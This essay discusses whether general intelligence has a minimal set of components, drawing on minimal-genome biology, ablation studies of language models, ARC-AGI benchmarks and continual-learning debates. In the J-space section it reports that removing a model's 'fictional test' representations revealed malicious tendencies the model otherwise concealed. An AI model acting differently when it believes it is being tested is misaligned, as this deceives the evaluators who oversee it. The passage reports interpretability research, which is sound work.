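Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), tried to build a bacterium with as few genes as possible. Unlike anyone looking for the components of general intelligence, they had a complete list of candidate parts, the bacterium's genes, and could easily tell whether a design worked, because a cell either grows into a colony or does not.

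Earlier researchers had looked for the minimal set of genes for life by comparing species. The first two bacteria with published genomes had 1,815 and 525 genes but only 256 in common, and some biologists proposed those 256 as the minimal set. But the genes that two species share are not necessarily enough to sustain life. If one species does an essential job with gene B and the other does it with gene C, neither gene is on the shared list, and a cell with only the shared genes cannot do that job.

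Hutchison and colleagues started from a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of mammals, with 901 genes. To find out which genes the bacterium could live without, they inserted a short piece of DNA at random places, which usually disables whichever gene it lands in. If cells with a disabled gene survived, they counted the gene as nonessential. They combined these results with what biochemists knew about each gene and deleted 440 genes from the design. They then divided the genome into eight segments and tested each reduced segment in a cell whose other seven segments were complete. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

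The main reason was that many genes are neither essential nor dispensable. Cells that lack one of them survive for a while but grow slowly. Hutchison and colleagues repeated the test and let the altered cells multiply for more than 40 generations, so slow growers died out of the population. They then classified 240 genes as essential, 432 as nonessential and 229 as quasi-essential, meaning a cell needs them to grow well.

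Their second design kept the quasi-essential genes. Each of its eight segments worked in an otherwise complete cell, but all eight together did not, because some genes were redundant. Two genes can do the same essential job, so a cell can survive losing either one but not both. If the designers delete one gene from segment 2 and its partner from segment 5, each segment works in its own test because the rest of the cell still has the partner gene, but a cell with both segments dies. *Bacterial genome reductions* reports that researchers also found such pairs in the bacterium *E. coli*.

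Testing every pair of 901 genes would have taken 405,450 experiments, so Hutchison and colleagues instead repeated the random insertions in a living cell with four reduced segments. Some genes that had seemed nonessential were now essential because other genes that could do the same job had been removed. The team identified 26 genes as candidates to put back. After further rounds of design, they had a cell called JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes.

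Nobody knew precisely what 149 of those genes, nearly a third of the total, did. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that biologists could not assign 79 of them even to a broad category. A later paper, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0*, puts the share of genes with unknown functions at about 15 percent. People can therefore assemble a sufficient set without understanding many of its parts. Expert knowledge was also an unreliable guide to which genes the cell needed. The first design left out 111 genes that the final cell kept and included 100 that the final cell turned out not to need.

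Even this set is only approximately minimal. The cell takes three hours to double, compared with one hour for the original. The designers could have removed a few more genes, but the cell would then have grown even more slowly. The set also depends on the cell's surroundings. The laboratory supplied plenty of glucose, so the cell kept all 15 genes for taking up and using glucose but lost 34 of the 36 for other sources of carbon.

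### Switching off parts of a language model

Researchers have run many removal experiments on attention heads, the units of a language model that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In some, they were trying to find the heads responsible for in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from text it has just received.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, for example, they make "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Removing these heads from small models sharply reduced in-context learning. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples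 demonstrates, such as translating words into French. Across twelve models, learning from examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads did little harm if the heads that belonged to both groups were kept.

The two studies partly disagree because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than words near its beginning, while Yin and Steinhardt measured how often a model answers correctly after a few examples. An attention head can matter for one kind of in-context learning and not the other, so which parts seem necessary depends on how researchers define the ability.

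Language models also have something like redundant genes. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads normally supply the name "Mary". When the researchers switched those heads off, others took over and the model did almost as well as before. Someone who looked only at the drop in performance would have concluded that the first heads hardly mattered.

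A larger removal experiment targeted a whole class of internal representations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from a theory in neuroscience that the brain has a shared workspace. On this theory, many specialised processes run separately, and a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once it enters the workspace, where all the processes can use it.

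To look for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, they calculated how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect its tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. For each word in the vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say it. They call the space of combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. When they told a model to count to five and introspect, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the instructions or the answer.

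With the J-space suppressed, the model could still speak fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space also plays no part in recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. Removing particular patterns had more specific effects. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns a model used to represent a situation as a fake or fictional test, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. In another model, training had improved ethical behaviour and filled the J-space with words such as "honest". Removing these words largely undid the improvement.

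This resembles the separation of puzzle solving from language that Woolgar and colleagues found in people with brain injuries. General damage is unlikely to explain the model's failures, since so many other abilities survived. However, the method mainly finds concepts that the model can express in a single word or part of one, so it probably captures only part of the workspace. The experiment also shows only that these models rely on the J-space. A model trained with the J-space blocked from the start might learn to reason by another route, as a young brain may do after an injury.

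### What a new harness added to GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that prompted many of the claims about GPT-6 Astra, has provided an unusually large experiment in adding parts. A player has to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. Later levels build on earlier ones, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

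When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by these two newer models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Their most common failure was to notice what an action did without turning it into a rule. Opus 4.7, for example, saw that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but never concluded that it should turn the container before pouring. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and sometimes completed a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next.

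The harness may have caused part of these models' poor performance, which an analyst could easily have attributed to an inability to form a world model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

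OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It kept the private reasoning, and instead of deleting old material it used compaction, which means summarising a long history and continuing from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the test underrated its models, but ARC Prize found a comparable effect when it tested Astra. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction.

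| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter scores 36 to 81 points higher than Standard when both use the same setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different settings, but this does not explain the gap between them. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter beats the best Standard run by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

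What the results cannot show is which of the two changes was responsible. If a is the gain from preserving the reasoning alone, b the gain from compaction alone, and c whatever the two add or lose in combination, then at maximum effort

a + b + c = 98.6 − 62.7 = 35.9.

All 35.9 points might come from preserving the reasoning, with compaction adding nothing, or each change might be useless without the other. Two more runs, each with only one of the changes, would settle this, but ARC Prize has not reported any. OpenAI says both changes helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no separate scores either. OpenAI also changed the record's length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), though it says the two limits are nearly equal for these games.

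People often compared Astra with its predecessor using a different harness for each. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison was between Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The new model therefore made a large improvement by itself, and the adapter added another.

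Astra achieved most of its best performance using only its own notes, in which it invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. The results therefore do not show that a system must retain its private reasoning to play these games well, and written notes and preserved reasoning may partly substitute for each other. But a system can have nearly all the abilities a task requires and still score far below its potential because its harness lacks one feature. Adding that feature can look like the sudden arrival of several abilities, so a harness change could be one route to accidental emergence.

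A model can also add parts itself. In a third harness, which let Astra run its own programs, Astra wrote map readers, search procedures and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together. Some additions don't help, though. In a contest for ARC-AGI-3 systems, ARC Prize recognised an entry whose best run had all its extra parts turned off.

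### Very small systems that solve puzzles

Researchers who build up from a small system try to find out how much they can leave out. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only two layers and 7 million parameters. It works on a question, a proposed answer and a kind of scratchpad. The network revises the scratchpad six times and then the answer once. It repeats this cycle three times in each of up to 16 improvement steps, so it runs as many as 336 times on one puzzle.

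The model did well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier tests in the series. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6 percent on the first test and 7.8 percent on the second, after about three days of training on four chips. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent, but a system built on the language model Grok 4 scored 79.6 and 29.4 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, lists the Tiny Recursive Model as the winner of the best paper award.

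The model has never learned a language, so these puzzles do not require one. But success on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence of success on another, even for models with nearly the same design. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained two versions, one with attention and one that replaces attention with a simpler way of combining information from different parts of the grid.

| Version | Hard Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
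|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Without attention | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Attention would seem harmful to someone who tested the model only on Sudoku, and essential to someone who tested it only on mazes. When Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged the Sudoku model from two layers to four, and reduced the number of repetitions to compensate, its score fell from 87.4 to 79.5 percent, apparently because the larger network fitted its thousand training puzzles too closely.

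Another of these experiments shows that a component can seem necessary until someone finds a way to do without it. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the answer and the scratchpad into a single internal state, the Sudoku score dropped to 71.9 percent. She concluded that the model needs both, because otherwise it has to store its answer in the space it uses for reasoning. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, then built a version with one state that beat the original by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes, using the same amount of data and computation.

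Their state consists of 512 channels that change at different speeds. After each run of the network, a channel's value becomes

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × latest output.

In the fastest channel a is 1, so it holds only the latest output. In the slowest a is 1/49, so each new output moves it about 2 percent of the way toward that output. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. Glass and colleagues argue that keeping the answer in a separate second state had helped because that state changed slowly, which kept the model from memorising its training puzzles. If so, the model needed something that changes slowly, and a second state was just one way to provide it. The original ablation correctly found that removing the second state did harm, but only in a design where nothing else changed slowly.

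Removing a part from a finished model can also give a different result from training a new model without it. On Sudoku, models that Jolicoeur-Martineau trained with far fewer repetitions scored 73.7 percent instead of 87.4. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) checked a finished model's answers after each round of repetition. It scored 38.25 percent after the first round, and further rounds raised this only to about 40.5. The tasks differ, so the comparison is inexact, but repetition may matter more while a model is learning than while it is solving a puzzle. Woolgar and colleagues raised the same possibility about language in childhood.

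Roye-Azar and colleagues found other parts that mattered more. The official procedure gives the model a thousand altered versions of each puzzle, for example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and takes the most common answer. Without this vote, accuracy fell from 40 to 29.25 percent. The model also receives a learned label for each puzzle. When the researchers replaced the label with a blank or a wrong one, accuracy fell to zero, even though the model still received the puzzle itself, so it is doubtful that the model could handle a new puzzle without a label.

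*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It repeatedly varies the most promising programs, guided by pattern detectors based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as counting and movement. AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Combined with a leading neural system, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard.

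Neither a neural network nor program search is necessary for solving at least some of these puzzles, since the Tiny Recursive Model does not search for programs and AlexNot has no neural network. The results are weaker evidence of what is sufficient, because both systems failed on most of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger describe the original test as a check for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. They have also used a version of AlexNot to rediscover equations from data in physics, biology and business, which widens its range but still leaves out most of what people can learn.

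The size of these systems is also a little misleading, because people built in some of the knowledge they rely on. The Tiny Recursive Model's developers present a rotated or recoloured grid as the same puzzle, so the model doesn't have to discover that rotation and colour don't affect the kind of rule it has to find. AlexNot's pattern detectors pick out the features of a grid that are worth examining. A general system would have to learn such things for itself in each new field, and neither experiment shows what it would need in order to learn them.

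### The experiment nobody has done

To find the minimal sets within a general intelligence, researchers would have to start with a system that everyone agrees is general and remove the candidate components, first one at a time and then in pairs. The ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list would require 55 altered systems, and researchers would have to test each one on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Ideally, they would also train each one from scratch without the missing parts, to see whether it learned to manage another way. If each system cost as much to train as a leading language model, hundreds of millions of dollars, the total would be many billions. Removing parts from a finished model would be far cheaper, but there are far more parts to consider. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs.

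Besides being expensive, removal experiments are hard to do on a system known to be general. People qualify as general, but researchers have to rely on whatever injuries happen to occur, which rarely damage exactly one component. With AI systems, researchers can choose what to remove, but they disagree about whether any of these systems is general, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra showed. Many of the faculties also have no known boundaries inside a model. Engineers can delete an attention head, but nobody knows how to remove a model's capacity for planning without affecting its reasoning.

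Removing components in pairs would not be enough if three components could each do the same job. Repeating the single removals in an already reduced system, as biologists do, would help if researchers could tell as easily as biologists can whether the reduced system still worked. A system that has lost some of its generality may still pass most tests, much as a cell without a quasi-essential gene survives the first few days.

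## The dispute over what present AI systems lack

Researchers argue about which missing components would explain what present AI systems do badly, because they cannot yet test components by removing them from a system that everyone accepts as general. Many think present systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training without losing earlier knowledge. Others think the systems learn too little from each example or do not understand how actions change the world. Some expect more training to close all of these gaps.

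### Changing weights and reading notes

Developers freeze a language model's weights before they release it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that praising or correcting the model in a chat does not change its weights. If a chatbot seems to remember a user from last week, the product has saved text from the earlier chats and put some of it into the model's input.

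One reason for freezing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network already knew. Researchers first observed this in small networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still suffer from it. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a tiny model predicts a café bill as

bill = a × coffees + b × cakes.

The model has trained only on bills for one coffee and one cake, which came to £6, and its weights for coffee (a) and cake (b) are both 3. It then trains on a new bill, £2 for a coffee alone. This moves a to 2 but leaves b at 3, because the bill included no cake, so the model now predicts £5 for a coffee and a cake. It has forgotten the correct total of £6, even though setting a to 2 and b to 4 would have fitted both bills.

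IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy, including replay and regularisation. Replay mixes old examples with new ones. Training on both café bills would produce the right prices, but the developer of a language model would have to repeat a great deal of old text. Regularisation makes important weights harder to change. If training the café model gave equal weight to keeping *a* at its old value and fitting the new bill, *a* would settle at 2.5 and both predictions would be 50 pence out.

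The remaining approach is to leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones. In low-rank adaptation, a popular version, engineers add the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but two thin tables that are 8 entries wide have only 65,536 in total. Updates therefore need few computing resources, but Transformer reports that the method cannot handle large changes of skill.

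Human brains seem to avoid the forgetting problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in groups of cells that overlap relatively little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Google's Titans design similarly adds a small memory network to a language model. This network changes its own weights during use when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. In a later Google design, Nested Learning, different parts of the network change at different speeds. The prototype beat a standard language model on several tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, says the results do not solve forgetting.

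Goodhart also gives reasons to keep weights frozen even if someone solves continual learning. Customers expect a product that worked yesterday to work today, and a model that kept learning might behave differently for each customer. Malicious users could also teach it to be racist. The lack of continual learning in commercial products is therefore partly a choice.

### Can notes replace learning?

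In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes the best-known argument that this gap is a major obstacle. After more than a hundred hours of trying to build language-model tools for his show, he found that the models did simple editing tasks moderately well but did not get better at them. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model the result, its next suggestions improved, but only until the session ended.

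Patel compares the usual remedy, improving the written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil longer written notes. Summaries have a similar weakness. The programming tool Claude Code often undid an improvement after summarising its session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Others think that a model could keep all its experience in its input. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from 2026, sets out this argument before disputing it. Employers often say that new staff need six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into the input, the model might not need to change its weights. Someone who read or heard 150 words a minute for six months of work, or 125 eight-hour days, would take in 9 million words, which is about 12 million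 tokens. The longest inputs that Transformer mentions hold 1 to 2 million tokens, so they would need to be only six to twelve times longer to fit the text.

But video would take up much more space, and models tend to perform worse as the input grows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short inputs and then run it on long ones. Patel adds that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere, and that what one copy of a model learns from its input never reaches the other copies. But people can't copy each other's memories either, so this last point shows only that changing the weights would be valuable, not that general intelligence requires it.

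Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei said he doubted that AI necessarily needed continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world without continual learning. He may be right, but a technology can do that without being generally intelligent.

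Recent experiments suggest that changing a model's weights and giving it notes to read help with different tasks. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could already know about them. Their method, Synapse, uses one model to write news articles and questions about the events and trains another on them. Google's Gemma 3 reached 79 percent accuracy with Synapse, compared with 54 percent with a rival method. The advantage was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. Looking up the answer in a database still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

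Another team had a model edit its own weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The model had 27 billion weights and no training tools, but it could write code to change its weights and test the result up to 20 times. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But in five of the eight reported sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Continual learning would require the gains to build on each other, but each session started from the original weights. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

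AI products still relied on notes in mid-2026. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes harnesses that insert text files into the model's input, sometimes with odd results. In one example, Claude answers a question about fruit flies and then relates it to the user's job search.

Part of this dispute is about definitions, because people use "continual learning" for both a mechanism, changing the weights during use, and an ability, improving with experience. A perfect memory for text would not count as the mechanism, but it might provide the ability. Patel suggests a good way to test for the ability, which is to ask whether an AI video editor would understand his preferences as well as a human editor would after six months in the job. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any office job this well by 2032. If a model with frozen weights passed, changing weights would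 be unnecessary for such work. A failure would not show that changing weights is necessary, because a model with better notes might still pass.

Patel expects companies to release partial versions of continual learning first. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he writes that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. He also points out that an AI could combine what all its copies learned in different jobs, and might become superintelligent this way without further advances in its design. If so, developers who added continual learning to improve an office assistant could create a superintelligence they had not planned.

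### Learning more from less

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also considers continual learning important. But in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that the most fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, and says a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

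For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, which would take 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour.

The comparison is not quite fair, because evolution gave the teenager good vision before the first lesson. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but replies that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which their ancestors never needed. He concludes that humans must have a better way of learning. That does not necessarily follow, since people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as judging quantities and distances.

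Sutskever thinks models could make better use of a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it is finished. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem before receiving a single score for all of them. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows immediately that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people make such judgements, and describes a patient who lost his emotions after brain damage. The patient could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. But Sutskever also says that a system can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly, so by his account it is useful but not necessary. He says he has ideas about the deeper principle but cannot discuss them, which leaves outsiders nothing to test. He expects scaling to keep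 improving models, as The Decoder (2025) reports, but thinks something important will still be missing.

The leading companies are betting that more training will overcome this weakness. They use reinforcement learning to train models on huge numbers of tasks whose answers a program can check, hoping the models will become good at picking up new skills within a session. Slow learning during training would then matter less, because a company pays to train a model once and then uses it billions of times.

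Dwarkesh Patel replies on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the tasks must also be easy to repeat. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task on identical copies of the software. They cannot all run the same election campaign, or even place the same order on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at programming, even though a computer can check success at both.

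Patel himself calls this disagreement an open empirical question. Developers could partly answer it by leaving a whole field out of a model's training, then measuring how quickly the model learns that field within a session compared with a person who is new to it.

### Observing and acting

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models will never be enough to reach human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting summaries of data instead of the raw data. In a video of a car driving past a tree, a model that predicts pixels has to predict how every leaf will move. JEPA converts the present and future frames into summaries and predicts one from the other, so it can ignore the leaves and follow the car. Its designers have to prevent it from giving every frame the same summary, which would make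 its predictions perfect but leave the summaries with no information about the video.

A robot using V-JEPA 2, one version of this design, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. This shows that the design works for short tasks, but not that a language model could never acquire the same knowledge. The theorems about world models do not settle the matter either, because they concern what information a general agent must have, not which design will acquire it.

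In LeCun's broader plan, a system also learns by acting. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture with three parts. System A learns from observation, as babies do with faces. At six months they can tell individual monkeys apart, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. System B learns from action, as when a child learns to walk by trial and error. System M selects what to pay attention to and when to observe or act.

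Dupoux and colleagues argue that System A, which learns by observation, and System B, which learns by action, make up for each other's weaknesses. Observation works well with large amounts of data, but it provides no way to choose which data to seek next, and it makes causes hard to distinguish from correlations. Action can reveal causes, but it needs many attempts. A robot with 200 joints, each with three positions, could adopt about 10⁹⁵ postures, far too many to try. System A can reduce the problem by finding a simpler description of the situation and of the useful movements. In one experiment, a program learned its own compact description of Atari games from the screen, and a game-playing system using that description did as well as one given a hand-coded description.

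System M would take over work that engineers now do, such as choosing data and deciding the order of training. Dupoux and colleagues propose building it through a process modelled on evolution, in which the system would learn during a simulated lifetime and an outer procedure would adjust M and the starting state of A and B between lifetimes. They present this as a roadmap, so nobody yet knows whether the three parts would be sufficient. It is also unclear whether M has to be a separate part. An AI company's models and engineers, considered as one system, can already do M's work. If the company gradually handed the engineers' decisions to its models, the models together could acquire this ability without anyone designing a System M.

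Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but no measurement supports this figure. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. The algorithm's main published results, from 2024, concern a network's ability to keep learning new things rather than to remember old ones. Sutton and LeCun have each founded a company to pursue their own approach, so both have a financial interest in the claim that language models are not enough.

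Language is a counterexample to the strongest claims about the need for action. In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that perhaps his only scientific surprise in 15 years was that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that some contact with the world came indirectly, through the people who rate a model's answers during training. The text also came from people who had acted in the world, so a system may be able to learn from their actions instead of its own.

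An experiment could test how much a system needs to act for itself in order to learn. One system would control a robot while another only received the recordings, and researchers would then compare how well each controlled the robot. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein did something similar with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked around while a mechanism carried the other along the same path, so both saw much the same things. The carried kittens could not use their vision to guide their paws properly, but recovered after a few days of moving freely. Kittens seem to need to move themselves to learn this skill, but a machine with a different design might not.

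### One or two breakthroughs, or many

In January 2026 Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling up existing ideas might be enough for AGI, but he leaned towards the view that it would take one or two more big breakthroughs. The gaps he listed were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the input and long-term planning, and he considers world models essential. That is more than two gaps, so he presumably expects some breakthroughs to close several of them, and the number of missing components depends on how one divides them up.

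Hassabis rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. He is sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, will be a key component of AGI. But both men doubt that scaling alone will be enough, and part of their disagreement is about labels. If one of DeepMind's models, which already learn from images and video, also gained a world model and lasting memory, LeCun could call it a new design and Hassabis could call it a foundation model with additions. An AGI with no language model in it would clearly be evidence against Hassabis's view.

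He also requires AGI to be capable of everything the human brain has achieved, including creating a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new style of art, as Picasso did. Hardly anyone has done either, so a system could lack this originality and still be as generally intelligent as most people.

Bakshi rejects the search for a single missing ingredient and lists 23 requirements drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that these requirements cannot be reduced to one another, so neither scaling alone nor any single advance in design can produce AGI. This conclusion does not follow, because the same training on text improved arithmetic, translation and grammar, which are not reducible to one another either.

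It can also be hard to tell whether a component is missing. Bakshi cites one study in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tests of theory of mind, and another in which language models did much worse after researchers reworded the questions. An analyst could reasonably mark theory of mind as present or absent on this evidence, depending on how reliable an ability has to be to count.

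### How earlier claims of necessity turned out

Researchers have often claimed that AI could not succeed without a certain component. Sometimes engineers later added the component, sometimes training produced it, and sometimes AI succeeded without it.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple early neural network, a single-layer perceptron, cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output unit adds the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire when either is on alone, so each weight must exceed t. But then the two weights together exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both are on.

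A middle layer solves the problem. One unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are, and the output unit fires only when the first does and the second does not. Networks with middle layers became practical after 1986, when backpropagation, a way to train them, became widely known. Minsky and Papert were right that the simple design lacked something, and engineers added it deliberately.

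In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions and changes those expressions. Many programmers of the time wrote rules by hand, such as several hundred if-then rules for diagnosing bacterial infections. Language models use language far better than programs with hand-written grammars ever did, which shows that using language well doesn't require hand-written rules.

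This does not refute Newell and Simon, because every digital computer manipulates symbols in some sense, even when it runs a neural network. If their claim means that thoughts themselves must consist of symbolic expressions, researchers would have to look for such expressions inside a capable network. If it requires only a computer that manipulates symbols, every AI system already meets that requirement, so the claim cannot help anyone find a missing component.

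In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is compositional, meaning that people build thoughts from reusable parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks do not guarantee this ability unless they implement a symbol system. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supported these doubts with experiments in which networks that had learned "jump" and commands such as "walk twice" usually failed at "jump twice".

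In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard type of network on a long series of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as well as people did. They had not added a symbolic part, so the missing ability came from training. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still be right that thought has to be compositional, and they could reply that the network had learned to implement a symbol system, but engineers did not have to build that system in. A change in the training data alone can therefore produce a missing ability, although Lake and Baroni chose their data to produce this one.

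The latest case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2025. It tests whether a system can give symbols a meaning, combine several rules and apply a rule differently in different contexts. ARC Prize said at the launch that scaling existing systems would not be enough and new ideas were needed. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, but the best AI systems scored about 3 percent in May 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own table of results, in which the best score was 95.0 percent.

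Both training and engineering contributed to this rise. Companies trained their models to reason for longer, and in late 2025 the start-up Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent with software that had it check and revise its answers. Models had probably also practised on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' standard colour code, in which 3 means green, without being given it. Nobody has published the experiments needed to separate these causes, such as training the same model without puzzles of this kind. The high scores therefore show that the gap on this test was not permanent, but they do not show that the models acquired the general ability the test was meant to measure.

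These four cases are too few and too famous to show how often claims of necessity fail. Even so, the time it took to overcome the obstacles varied widely, from 18 months for ARC-AGI-2 to 17 years for the perceptron and 35 years for compositional thought.

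## How AI systems gain abilities nobody trained for

Lake and Baroni chose their training data to produce the ability they wanted. But developers often train a model to do one thing and later find that it can do another. AI researchers call this emergence, but they also use the word for things that need not be accidental.

### What researchers mean by emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) identifies three kinds of claim that researchers make about emergence in language models. Some mean that an ability improves sharply as models or their training data grow. Others mean that a model can do something its developers did not specifically train it to do. The term can also mean that a model has formed an internal model of the world, although it learned only to predict the next word.

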